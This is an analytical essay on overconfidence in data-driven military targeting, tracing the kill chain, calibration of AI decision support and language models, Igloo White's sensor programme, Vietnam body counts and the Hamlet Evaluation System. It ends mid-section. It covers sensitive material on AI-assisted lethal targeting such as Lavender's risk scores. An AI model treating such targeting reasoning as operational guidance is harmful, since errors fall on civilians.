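# Overconfidence in Data-Driven Targeting: The Record from Igloo White to Maven

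## What a data-driven targeting programme does and what overconfidence in one means

A data-driven targeting programme finds, chooses and assesses military targets mainly from sensor readings or machine-processed records. Armed forces have run such programmes since the 1960s. Their sources have ranged from microphones dropped into jungle to logs of telephone calls, but the output has changed little: a list of targets and, after the attacks, a count of things destroyed.

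Igloo White, which the United States ran from 1968 to 1973, used air-dropped sensors to find trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in Laos. In the same war American commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead and, from 1967, by computerised scores for the security of South Vietnamese hamlets. NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999 met a Yugoslav army that put out decoys. From 2008 American drone strikes in Pakistan killed people whom analysts had picked out by their behaviour, without knowing their names. Israel has used two systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets in the Gaza war that began in 2023. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, gave its name to the Maven Smart System, and American forces reportedly used that system heavily in the 2026 war against Iran, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

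These cases raise two questions. Does the record give reason to expect that armed forces will trust AI decision support, the software that now ranks and recommends targets, more than they should? And which checks would reveal misplaced trust?

### One target through the kill chain

"Kill chain" is soldiers' term for the steps from detecting a possible target to assessing the strike. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose the target is a truck parked at night under trees beside a dirt road, in an area where the enemy moves rockets by truck.

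**Detection.** A drone's infrared camera picks up a warm oblong. The camera has detected only heat and shape, so calling the object a vehicle is already an inference. American joint doctrine, *JP 3-60* (2018), uses the term "emerging target" for a detection that deserves a closer look. Staff often do not yet know how important it is, or whether it is a target at all. They may discard it, keep watching it or enter it on the no-strike list.

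**Identification.** More sensors turn to the oblong to establish what it is and exactly where it is. They record its length, the spacing of its axles and perhaps a nearby radio signal, and from these an analyst infers that it is a military truck. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type it is, and, where possible, what it intends, which a camera does not record. If the truck drives off, someone must also infer that the truck in the next picture is the same one. If the track breaks, staff have to fix the target again and may have to find it again.

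A target **nomination** is a proposal, by a person or a machine, to attack a particular target, such as a truck. It adds a claim that the target is relevant, in this case that the truck carries rockets and that destroying it would serve the commander's aims. It need not add any observation.

**Decision.** Staff check the nomination against the rules of engagement and the law of war, match a weapon to it and predict the harm to nearby civilians. Someone with the authority then approves or refuses the attack. This can be the slowest step, so it is an obvious place to save time. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that a shorter decision cycle brings more risk because it leaves less time for detailed coordination.

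In the strike, the bomb falls and the crew see an explosion on video at the chosen coordinates. They only infer from the track that the truck was still there and that it was the one the analyst identified an hour earlier.

**Battle damage assessment** is the estimate, made after a strike, of what the weapon hit and what effect it had. Under *JP 3-60* it comes in three phases. One or two hours after information arrives, assessors report a hit or a miss, usually from a single source. A fuller report follows at four to six hours and covers whether the target can still do its job, which assessors infer from the physical damage and other intelligence. A daily report then estimates the effect on the whole target system, in this case the enemy's supply of rockets. Video of a burning truck is good evidence about the truck, poorer evidence about the cargo, and very weak evidence about how many rockets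 will reach the front next week. Assessors also have to consider whether the enemy has deliberately made the damage look larger or smaller than it was.

None of these steps guarantees ground truth, meaning what was actually at the target, as established by evidence independent of the system being tested. Someone generally has to inspect the site to establish that. *JP 3-60* recommends sending engineers, tacticians and intelligence analysts to examine the damage in person, mostly after combat has ended.

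Small uncertainties in the chain also compound. Suppose the identification is 90% likely to be right, the track 95% likely to have stayed on the same truck, the truck 95% likely to have been there at impact, and the bomb 90% likely to have disabled it. If the four are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 73%. A headquarters that considers only the 90% for identification overstates its success, even if each estimate is accurate.

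### What AI decision support adds, and what it leaves alone

An AI decision support system is software that uses machine learning or language models to recommend or rank options, which a person may accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support itself to the 1970s, when systems relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added expert knowledge. Developers of the newer systems train a model on large volumes of data instead of writing out the rules.

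A classifier trained on example images can mark the oblong under the trees as a truck, even though nobody has written a rule for what trucks look like. Fusion software, such as MetaConstellation from the American company Palantir, can combine the infrared picture with radar tracks, intercepted calls and social media posts. A language model can summarise the file in a paragraph for the officer who decides. The system can also rank the truck against hundreds of other nominated targets.

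According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender ranked people by a risk score based on phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence, and flagged those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Gospel does similar work on buildings and infrastructure. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so descriptions of how it works deserve some caution.

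These additions help staff handle the volume of data, but they also put more inference between the sensor and the person who decides. A summary can omit the word "possibly". Two sources that seem to confirm each other may both come from the same intercepted call, in which case their agreement adds no evidence.

With AI decision support, a human operator still makes the final decision, and Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* treats this as the difference between such systems and autonomous weapons. The camera still records heat, and assessors still infer lost function from visible damage. Jesse Crifasi, in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes machine learning for every phase of the US Army's targeting method, including damage assessment. But Crifasi also notes that, in military usage, a target is "destroyed" only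 if it cannot perform its primary function for the rest of the mission. No program can establish that from a picture taken an hour after the strike.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Calibration is the match between how sure a system or person claims to be and how often they are right. A well-calibrated model that puts its answers at 80% is correct on 80% of them. Overconfidence is claimed certainty higher than the observed rate of being right, and Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compute it by subtraction:

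overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct

If a system labels 100 target nominations "90% sure" and ground truth later shows that 70 were right, the system is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Its users had reason to expect ten mistakes but got thirty.

One bad strike does not prove that a system is overconfident, since a calibrated system also gets one in ten of its 90% nominations wrong. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, gives the example of a general who sees a 70% chance of winning a battle and loses it. The general may have judged poorly or been unlucky, and only a large set of such judgments can separate the two. A system whose 90% labels were exactly right would still score seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time, but it would practically never score 70 or fewer out of 100.

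An average can also hide large errors in both directions. Michael and colleagues tested 11 language models and found an average confidence of 88% against 79% correct, a gap of nine points. On the hardest items in one test, where the task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models' average confidence was 34% when the true probability of being right was under 10%. On easy tests they tended to be underconfident. A targeting system with the same pattern could seem underconfident in trials on clear daylight images and be badly overconfident about trucks under trees.

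### Scores, operators and institutions

Software passes the number on a target nomination to a person, and it then goes into an organisation's reports. The software, the person and the organisation can each be overconfident even if the other two are not.

A model's score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that it is right nine times out of ten. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 language models and asked for a probability with each answer. It graded them by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Five of the 15 did worse than someone who guesses at random and always states 25%. These were general-purpose models answering quiz questions, so the result gives no error rate for any targeting system, but it suggests that assuming a stated probability is reliable would be unwise.

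Operators are also prone to overconfidence in their own judgments. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* covers more than 60,000 judgments by nearly 2,000 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. Statements that they rated 90% likely to be true were true about 58% of the time. The officials were answering surveys and put in less effort than they would for a real decision, so the figure reflects their intuitions rather than the judgments they make at work. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. An operator may also rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, which psychologists call automation bias.

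An institution can be overconfident even when its assessors are not. Suppose assessors correctly rate each of ten trucks as 70% likely to have been destroyed. If headquarters drops the probabilities and reports ten trucks destroyed, when the evidence supports about seven, the institution is overconfident by 30 percentage points, although neither the software nor any assessor exaggerated. Doctrine leaves room for this. Where no damage data exist, *JP 3-60* allows analysts to enter a predicted result as a placeholder and update it as information comes in. An assessments cell then combines the components' individual assessments. *JP 3-60* also acknowledges that such estimates become less faithful the further they move from the direct effects of the strike.

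### Why a poor system can be safer than a good one

A classifier is overconfident when it is right less often than its label states, which can happen even if it is highly accurate. If a classifier is right 60% of the time and labelled 60%, it is inaccurate but perfectly calibrated, and its users know to send a second drone before anyone considers a weapon. A classifier that is right 95% of the time and labelled 99.9% is far more accurate, but it makes fifty times as many errors as its users expect, and they may already have stopped sending the second drone.

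Jules Hurst, in a guide for defence professionals in the same Modern War Institute collection, argues that an algorithm with 70% accuracy would still be useful in some applications if its users know roughly how accurate it is in different scenarios. Hurst would let an algorithm run unsupervised only if the likely harm from a mistake is small compared with the benefit, the harm is reversible, or an operator can limit the risk. An air strike is not reversible, so a system whose error rate is known may be safe to use for pointing sensors but still unsafe for choosing what to bomb.

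Calibration does not guarantee usefulness either. If 70 of every 100 trucks on the road carry rockets, software that labels every truck "70%" is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in choosing between them. Poorly calibrated scores, meanwhile, can still rank cases usefully. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose open mathematical conjectures and estimated its chance of settling each. Its average estimate on the 87 usable problems was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. It solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or above and five of the other 70, so the ranking was useful even though the estimates were far too high to use as probabilities. Scores like these could sensibly decide which possible target a drone inspects next, but they would badly mislead an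 officer who read them as the chance that a target nomination is right.

People can learn to make the correction themselves. In the experiments in *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants worked with an AI whose confidence scores were too high, too low or reversed (higher confidence meant lower accuracy), and they learned to adjust in every condition. But to learn this, people need to find out which answers were right, and those who approved the strike on the truck may never find out what it was carrying.

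## What the Igloo White sensors could and could not show

Officers in a control room in Thailand used Igloo White's sensors to work out where trucks were moving on jungle roads in Laos. They passed the positions on but usually heard nothing back, so they seldom learned what had set the sensors off. They were often right that something was moving, but a microphone in a tree gave little help in telling whether it was a truck or a tank, what it carried or why it was going south. This limitation affected even the programme's clearest success.

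### A barrier in place of bombing

The programme grew out of US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara's doubts about bombing North Vietnam. He had expected Operation Rolling Thunder, the air campaign that began in early 1965, to push Hanoi into giving up the war in the South. But by 1966 troops and supplies were still coming down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads and paths through Laos. McNamara reckoned that for each extra thousand sorties a month, the US would lose four aircraft and their crews and spend $20 million, with only a marginal effect on the enemy. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon, suggested a line of barbed wire and mines instead.

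Most senior officers disliked the idea of a barrier. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Igloo White* (2004), the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that it would need six or seven army divisions and up to 48 months. Admiral Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, thought it would tie down too many troops and probably fail. McNamara turned to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who did short studies for the Pentagon. In August 1966 they reported that the bombing had had no measurable direct effect on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. They proposed scattering sensors and small mines along the infiltration routes and sending aircraft to attack whatever set them off. They put the cost at about $800 million, not counting the aircraft.

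The scientists were fairly careful about what they promised. According to *The War against Trucks* (Nalty, 2005), an official Air Force history, they warned that results would be slow to appear because supplies already on the road would keep the war going for a time. They expected the enemy to trick the sensors, sweep the mines and open new routes outside the watched area. But McNamara had already decided to test the concept when the study began, so the study could shape the project but had little chance of stopping it. He appointed a general to build the barrier before the Joint Chiefs had given their verdict on the report.

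North Vietnamese artillery soon disrupted work on the manned line of strongpoints inside South Vietnam, and the line never became more than a few bases. The electronic half, in Laos, went ahead and was named Igloo White in June 1968. Its main user, the Seventh Air Force, had modest expectations at first. In its operation plan of August 1967, quoted in *IGLOO WHITE (Initial Phase)* (Gatlin, 1968), it warned that the system "should not be viewed as a panacea" and described it as an addition to existing efforts.

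Nalty puts the surveillance equipment at $1.68 billion, the related weapons and aircraft changes at $450 million, and the running costs at about $200 million a year. Other accounts give about $1 billion a year. The higher figure may be the cost of the air strikes that the sensors supported, which one estimate puts at $18.2 million a week, or roughly $950 million a year.

### From a tremor to an air strike

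Aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors over the life of the programme. The acoustic sensors, adapted from the Navy's submarine-hunting buoys, mostly came down by parachute and hung in the trees. The seismic sensors, which registered vibrations in the earth, buried themselves like darts, leaving only an antenna disguised as weeds above the ground. Crews usually dropped five or six sensors in a line, or "string", along a road so that at least three would survive. Batteries ran down within weeks, and many sensors failed early. Gatlin records that crews dropped 886 sensors in one part of Laos between December 1967 and late March 1968, and that 177 were still working at the end of that period.

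The sensors' signals were too weak to reach Thailand, so aircraft circled overhead day and night to relay them to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom air base. Task Force Alpha, a unit of about 400 people, ran the centre. The relay lost 40–60% of the data at first and about 17% by early 1969, according to *IGLOO WHITE, July 1968* (Caine, 1970), an Air Force report on the 18 months from that date.

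At the centre, IBM 360 computers sorted the signals by sensor. Every five minutes each assessment officer, typically a lieutenant, received a printout showing the percentage of each of the previous 50 minutes for which each sensor had been active. Much of it looked random, and the officer searched it for sensors going off one after another along the road, as they should when a convoy passed. The order gave the direction of travel, the delay between sensors gave the speed, and the length of each activation gave a rough idea of the number of trucks.

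Gatlin gives the example of five trucks moving north at 17 kilometres an hour. The arithmetic is simple. If two sensors are 850 metres apart and the second goes off three minutes after the first, then:

speed = 850 metres ÷ 3 minutes ≈ 283 metres a minute ≈ 17 kilometres an hour

At that speed the convoy will reach a stretch of open road 5.1 kilometres further on in 18 minutes. The prediction holds only if the officer knows exactly where both sensors landed and the convoy keeps its speed and stays on the road. Sensors often landed off target, and Task Force Alpha's commander considered accurate delivery the most pressing problem in the operation.

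In Commando Bolt, an operation that began in November 1969, a fighter pilot and an intelligence officer sat at screens showing a map of the road, on which a "worm" crept forward at the speed the computer had calculated. The screens also showed the expected arrival times at strike points chosen in advance. The pair picked a point and a minute, and jets flying by radio navigation dropped cluster bombs there, over an area about 3,000 feet long that reached 1,100 feet to either side of the target. The worm looked like a moving truck, but the computer had drawn it from a handful of sensor activations and an assumption of steady speed.

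Nobody involved in such an attack had to see a truck. At a Pentagon briefing in February 1971, Brigadier General William Evans, who was in charge of the Air Force's use of sensors, acknowledged that the sensors could not locate each truck accurately enough to bomb it precisely, so aircraft attacked the whole zone where the trucks were believed to be.

Assessment officers rarely learned the outcome of their target reports. According to Caine, by mid-January 1970 crews had been unable to observe the results of 64% of the jet strikes, mainly because of the weather. In the early months, a controller in another aircraft decided whether to send anyone to look at a reported target, and only a small share were checked. Every assessment officer Gatlin interviewed wanted more reports from people who had seen the road. Without that feedback, the officers had little chance to learn from their errors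 the way the participants in *Learning to Trust* had.

### Why the sensors worked at Khe Sanh

In January 1968 North Vietnamese divisions surrounded the Marine base at Khe Sanh, near the Laotian border. American commanders diverted sensors to its defence, and by the end of the month aircraft had dropped 316 of them, in 44 strings, around the base and the nearby infiltration routes. The Marines were wary at first but later credited the sensors with 40% of the intelligence reaching the centre that coordinated their artillery and air support.

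Conditions at Khe Sanh suited the sensors unusually well. The area was small, and the defenders knew where the enemy was trying to go. Few Marines went far outside the perimeter, so movement beyond it was probably hostile. Artillery was in range and ready to fire. Officers mainly needed to know whether anybody was on a particular slope at that moment, and they could come close to establishing that from a sensor activation.

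American bombs and shells set off so many sensors that the assessment officers could not log all the activations until they found ways to screen some out. One model of hand-planted seismic sensor, designed for quiet jungle, lowered its sensitivity so far in the noise at Khe Sanh that it stopped detecting columns of trucks or people.

More importantly, the sensors around Khe Sanh could not show the intentions of the soldiers they detected. At the end of January, during the Tet holiday, communist forces attacked cities all over South Vietnam. Nalty writes that the American command had evidence of some coming attack but considered the threat to Khe Sanh much more dangerous. The expected major assault on the base never came. The sensors had correctly registered large numbers of soldiers in the hills, but the signals would have been much the same whether those soldiers meant to storm Khe Sanh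 or to keep American attention away from the cities.

A sister project shows how much the setting mattered. From September 1969 the Air Force used the same kinds of sensors near Pleiku, in the Central Highlands, to detect people infiltrating from Cambodia. A 1971 Air Force report, *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*, lists one year's results: 4,178 valid detections, 938 artillery missions, 11 air strikes and six enemy soldiers known to have died. The true toll may have been higher, since thick jungle hid casualties. But artillery took 20 minutes on average to respond, and people on foot can move off a trail in much less time. Even if the detections were accurate, the gunners may have learned only where somebody had recently been.

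### What an activation meant

Wind, thunder, rain, gunfire and animals, especially frogs, set off sensors in Laos, so a single activation was weak evidence. A sequence of activations along a string of sensors was much stronger evidence, because it could show something moving down the road at a vehicle's speed, such as 17 kilometres an hour.

The evidence suggests that the officers counted trucks quite well on roads that had sensors. Caine cites a Seventh Air Force study in which their counts came very close to what airborne controllers saw. In a ten-day trial in January 1970, observation aircraft carried their own receivers for the sensor signals. The crews picked up 31 sequences that seemed to be trucks, checked 15 of them and sighted 31 trucks. The trial used only two strings of sensors, so it does not give a general error rate, but the programme seldom had such a direct check against what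 was on the road.

Finding parked trucks was harder. Task Force Alpha's technicians could switch on microphones near suspected truck parks. When they did this at random, they heard trucks 6% of the time. In 1971 they tried listening only after an alert from a new sensor that detected the electrical pulses of petrol engines, and the rate rose to 50%. This made much better use of their time. Listening still failed to confirm trucks after half of the alerts, although trucks with their engines off would have been impossible to hear.

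The sensors gave even less information about what kind of vehicle was passing. The engine detector did not respond to diesels, which allowed some indirect guesses, but in 1971 Task Force Alpha still could not distinguish diesel tanks and bulldozers from vehicles with ordinary petrol engines. *Analysis of Tactical Intelligence Experience in Southeast Asia* (Johnson, Joyce and colleagues, 1974) was written for the Pentagon's research agency after the American withdrawal. It found that Igloo White gave the best measure of traffic on the trail and was the only source that worked around the clock in all weather, but that it could not separate tanks, trucks and artillery. None of the sensors could weigh a load, so a truck full of rice counted the same as a truck full of shells.

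The Air Force nevertheless produced estimates in tons. Caine reports that the flow through the trail fell from 29 tons a day in November 1968 to 12 tons a day in November 1969, while sensor activations rose from 7,072 to 10,060. He treats both changes as signs of success. Both could be if bombing destroyed more of the cargo on the way, but counting both as success makes it hard to say what result would have counted against the programme. The estimated tonnage would also have fallen if drivers had switched to roads without sensors, and Johnson and colleagues concluded that coverage was too limited for a full calculation of how much was getting through.

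### Roads without sensors

A sensor could detect activity only near where it landed. Analysts chose those locations from photographs and intelligence reports on known or suspected traffic, so the sensors mostly monitored places where the analysts already believed there was traffic. In 1971 the sensor strings covered 3.5% of the Laotian routes that vehicles could use, according to *Sensors, Sensor-Related Devices and Special Uses*.

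That figure makes coverage sound worse than it was. One string of sensors in a mountain pass can count everything that goes through the pass. The method fails when traffic can go another way, and the trail had many alternative routes. A North Vietnamese logistics chief cited by Nalty put the network at about 4,000 miles of roads, rivers and paths, some running side by side so that traffic could bypass a blocked stretch. Other estimates go up to about 12,000 miles. They may not be counting the same things, but a threefold difference suggests that outsiders knew the trail poorly. The Air & Space Forces Association notes that North Vietnamese engineers were adding one or two miles of road a day even at the height of the bombing, and that there were entire routes Task Force Alpha did not know about.

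Errors caused by unknown roads are particularly hard to notice. If a string of sensors on a known road goes quiet, analysts can at least ask whether the traffic has stopped or the batteries have died. An unknown road has no sensors, so its traffic is left out of the count without any sign that the total is incomplete.

Task Force Alpha's staff understood the problem. For a while they planted microphones in suspected storage areas to find out whether the areas were in use. Critics inside the unit pointed out that choosing a site took so much photography and visual searching that the staff already knew whether it held anything worth attacking by the time the microphones were in place. The unit cut back on these microphones in 1969 and revived the idea with better equipment in 1971.

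During the first big bombing campaign that used the system, from November 1968 to April 1969, sensors helped locate in real time only slightly more than 20% of the targets that aircraft attacked and 15% of the trucks. People looking out of aircraft provided more information about the trail than any other source. Nalty judges that the campaigns did no more than inconvenience the enemy, partly because of the jungle, the limits of the technology, North Vietnamese resilience and inadequate information about the trail.

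### The 1972 invasion

Confidence in the centre was still growing in late 1971. For the coming dry season, when traffic on the trail was heaviest, the Air Force planned to give Task Force Alpha control of strike aircraft so it could send them straight to the targets its sensors found. At the end of March 1972, North Vietnam invaded the South with infantry, artillery and tanks.

Some of the force came directly across the border between the two Vietnams, where sensors in Laos could not have detected it. But the Air & Space Forces Association describes tanks that had travelled the whole length of the trail undetected. Representative Joseph Addabbo raised the failure with a Colonel Moran, who replied, in substance, that the system had detected the traffic but not the change of plan.

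Those two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A passing tank shakes the ground and sets off a seismic sensor, but an officer who cannot tell a tank from a truck on the printout will log it as one more vehicle heading south. The system has then detected a vehicle but missed the more important fact that it is a tank. Foot soldiers were even easier to miss. The part of the system meant to detect them had stopped when its sensors were sent to Khe Sanh, and the small mines meant to make a noise when stepped on had proved largely ineffective by July 1968.

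Moran's distinction also holds for traffic that the officers counted correctly. Trucks poured down the trail every dry season, whether or not an offensive was coming. Suppose that heavy traffic is certain before an offensive and also occurs in eight out of ten dry seasons without one. If an analyst starts by putting the chance of an offensive at 20%, seeing heavy traffic should raise it only to about 24%:

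0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24

The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies more generally. A more accurate count of the trucks would barely change the answer, because analysts would expect a similar count whether or not an invasion was coming. They needed evidence that would differ between the two cases, such as the type of vehicle, a captured order or a prisoner who knew the plan. Johnson and colleagues found that sources of intelligence worked best in combination and that sensors did not replace the others.

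McNamara's planners designed Igloo White to find trucks for aircraft to bomb. Predicting North Vietnamese strategy was a job for the whole of American intelligence, so it would be unfair to judge Igloo White purely as a warning system. But its supporters described it more broadly. In 1970 Senator Barry Goldwater suggested that the electronic battlefield might be one of the greatest steps forward in warfare since gunpowder. In 1971 an Air Force officer told *Armed Forces Journal* that the Americans had wired the trail "like a drugstore pinball machine" and that the enemy, who used to have darkness and trees to hide in, now had "nothing".

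Task Force Alpha's own staff, who read the printouts, were far less confident than the public claims were. In the same year they reported two serious deficiencies. They could not pick out the diesel tanks and bulldozers that North Vietnam was increasingly using in Laos, and they could not properly watch the enemy's many truck parks and depots. Task Force Alpha had asked for a combined sensor that would help with both problems, but the Air Force did not expect to receive any before October 1972, about six months after the tanks arrived.

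## How progress measures replaced the aims they stood for

A proxy metric is an easily counted quantity that people use in place of the aim that matters. In Igloo White, the Air Force wanted to know how much North Vietnam could deliver to its forces in the South, and it counted trucks on a road as a proxy. Most organisations need proxies, since an aim like "a South Vietnamese government that can survive" has no natural unit. But proxies fail for different reasons, and more careful counting fixes only some of these failures.

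Some proxies never track the aim, so they can rise for years without any progress toward it. Others track it until people gain something by raising the number. This second problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the Bank of England economist Charles Goodhart. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy can also be accurate and honestly reported but measure the wrong thing, as the truck counts did before the 1972 invasion.

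In earlier wars the proxies had been better. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009) gives the example of Normandy in 1944, where officers could measure progress by ground taken and Germans killed or captured, and both brought victory closer. South Vietnam had no front line, so the ground a unit held on a given day was a poor measure of progress.

### The arithmetic of attrition

The body count was the number of enemy dead that units reported after a fight. It was the main American measure of progress in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968, according to *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden 2014), a short history of how the US military has assessed its wars. Daddis disputes the common claim that the Army used nothing else, since it also tried to measure pacification (the effort to bring the countryside under government control) and the training of South Vietnamese forces.

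Of the measures of progress in Vietnam, the body count suited the American strategy best. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, McNamara and Secretary of State Dean Rusk gave General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, several goals for the year, including wearing down enemy forces as fast as the enemy could put men into the field and raising the share of the population living in secure areas. Westmoreland thought attrition had to come first.

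Planners called the moment when losses overtook replacements the "crossover point":

change in enemy strength = local recruits + soldiers arriving from the North − losses

The crossover point, when enemy losses exceed replacements, depends on a small difference between large, uncertain numbers. Suppose the enemy gains 8,000 soldiers a month and American units report 9,000 enemy dead. The enemy seems to be shrinking by 1,000 a month. If the true number of dead is 30% lower, at 6,300, the enemy is growing by 1,700 a month. These monthly figures are invented, but the size of the error is realistic. Pentagon officials believed that the department's total of 950,765 communist soldiers killed from 1965 to 1974 should be cut by 30%. Official statistics showed the war passing the crossover point in December 1966, more than eight years before it ended.

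The theory also assumed that Hanoi could not send many more men or tell its units to fight less often. Even a perfect count would not have measured most of what the United States wanted. In Mushen and Schroden's view, the most fundamental problem with the body count, whatever its accuracy, was that it came from a strategy that did not fit a counterinsurgency.

Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, is a fair example. Eighteen American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions took part, and aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of munitions on the area north-west of Saigon. One of the commanding generals was extremely satisfied with the results. Daddis considers the gains short-lived because the Americans, while hunting for enemy units, overlooked the political organisation in the villages that gave the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, much of their power.

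### How units counted, and what they gained by it

Units sent in their body counts after each action, and analysts at Westmoreland's headquarters processed them by computer. Often nobody could confirm these counts. Units also differed in whom they counted, and some included civilians. In "free-fire zones", where American forces treated anyone present as hostile, official reports did not distinguish dead soldiers from dead civilians.

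High body counts brought promotions, medals and time off from field duty, and command posts kept running "box scores" on chalkboards, according to evidence that Blanken and Lepore (2012) collect from earlier histories in *Performance Measurement in Military Operations*. Westmoreland commended the 11th Infantry Brigade for killing 128 of the enemy at My Lai, but the dead were civilians whom the brigade's soldiers had massacred.

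For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired Army general, surveyed 173 generals who had served in Vietnam, and 61% of those who replied said the body count was often inflated. One called it "a fake – totally worthless". Others blamed the intense interest McNamara and Westmoreland took in the count. In a 1970 Army study of military professionalism, junior officers described quotas and orders to go out and recount until they had enough bodies.

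Captured weapons give a rough measure of the error in body counts, which generals' opinions cannot. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta, American forces reported more than 10,000 enemy dead and recovered 748 weapons, or about one for every 14 bodies. Some guerrillas were unarmed, and comrades sometimes carried weapons away, but the Army's Inspector General estimated that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

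The totals for the whole war are harder to interpret. Vietnam's defence ministry later gave 849,018 military dead for 1955 to 1975, about a third of them outside combat, and more than 300,000 soldiers are still missing. The American total may not be far off, depending on how many of the missing are added. Units included civilians in their counts and missed soldiers who died out of sight, and these errors partly cancel. A roughly correct total is therefore no reason to trust any single report.

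Goodhart's law explains only part of the body count's failure, though writers often treat the count as a textbook case. Rewards clearly corrupted the reports as a record of enemy dead. For the law to explain the rest, the count would have had to track the larger aim before anyone rewarded it, and there is little sign that it ever did. If every unit had counted honestly, Washington would have had a better estimate of enemy losses but still would not have known whether the Saigon government was gaining support.

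### Why the leadership believed the numbers

Blanken and Lepore model mathematically how such a metric makes leaders overconfident. In their model, a government cannot see what its army is doing in the field or how much good that does, so it has to rely on a number. The number both informs the government and gives the army something to pursue. In their example, the enemy is either weak or strong, and the army can attack directly or indirectly.

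| Enemy | Attack | Value to the government | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Direct | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Weak | Indirect | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Strong | Direct | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Strong | Indirect | 5 | 1 | 1 |

An army that maximises Metric 1 always chooses the better attack. But it scores 1 every time, so the government cannot tell whether it has gained 20 or 5. An army that maximises Metric 2 scores 1 against a weak enemy and 2 against a strong one, so the government knows exactly what is happening, but the army always chooses the worse attack.

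Overconfidence comes in when the government does not know whether its army is pursuing the aim or the number. Suppose a certain score would mean a value of 20 from an army that pursues the aim and 5 from one that pursues the number. If the government thinks there is a 40% chance that its army pursues the aim, it expects

0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11

If the army is in fact pursuing the number, the true value is 5. This can happen without anyone lying. But the proof assumes that the government cannot tell from the score which kind of army it has.

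Blanken and Lepore argue that American soldiers in the Second World War had every reason to pursue victory, since they went home when they won. In Vietnam they went home after a year, whatever the state of the war, and career officers had one tour in which to earn a promotion. In November 1967 Westmoreland told Americans that the end of the war was in sight, and President Johnson's approval rating rose ten points in a month. The history fits their model, but two wars are too few to test it, and Westmoreland had other reasons to sound hopeful in public.

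### Grading the hamlets

The Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) came closer to measuring the aim. The Pentagon created it on McNamara's instructions to measure how secure the South Vietnamese people were. Its files run from January 1967 to January 1974, according to the National Archives' *List of Scanned Documentation*. South Vietnam had 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets, and each month the senior American adviser in each district graded every hamlet there.

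The adviser graded each hamlet from A to E on 18 indicators in six groups. Three groups dealt with security: Viet Cong military activity, Viet Cong political activity, and the hamlet's own defences. The other three dealt with development in local government, health, education, welfare and the economy. A counted as 5 and E as 1, and the average gave the hamlet its overall grade. Hamlets under Viet Cong control had a separate category. Headquarters in Saigon then published the percentage of the population living in hamlets graded A, B or C, under the label "relatively secure".

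Averaging the indicators hid important differences between hamlets. A hamlet with a D on every security indicator and a B on every development indicator averages 3.0, or a C, the same as a hamlet with a C on everything, even though the first has a clinic and a guerrilla presence. RAND's *Item Analysis of the HES (Hamlet Evaluation System)* found that two factors, security and development, accounted for about 95% of the variation that the indicators had in common. Separate scores for security and development would therefore have kept most of the information in the ratings, but officials usually quoted a single number.

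### What the reliability study found

In 1967 the Army hired the Simulmatics Corporation to check the ratings. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) conceded at the start of *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* that they could not test whether the ratings were accurate, because nobody had an independent standard of pacification. They could only test whether different observers agreed.

The team interviewed advisers in 40 districts. In 28 of these, students from Saigon also questioned 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The team converted the interviews into Hamlet Evaluation System (HES) grades and correlated them with the advisers' own grades. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement on which hamlets were better, and 0 would mean no agreement.

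| Compared with the advisers' grades | All indicators | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 0.07 | – | – |
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The team's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

The villagers' overall grade was within one letter of the adviser's in 68.9% of hamlets, only slightly more than the 66.8% expected by chance. Where they differed by more than one letter grade, the adviser was more optimistic than the villagers in 29% of all hamlets and more pessimistic in 2%.

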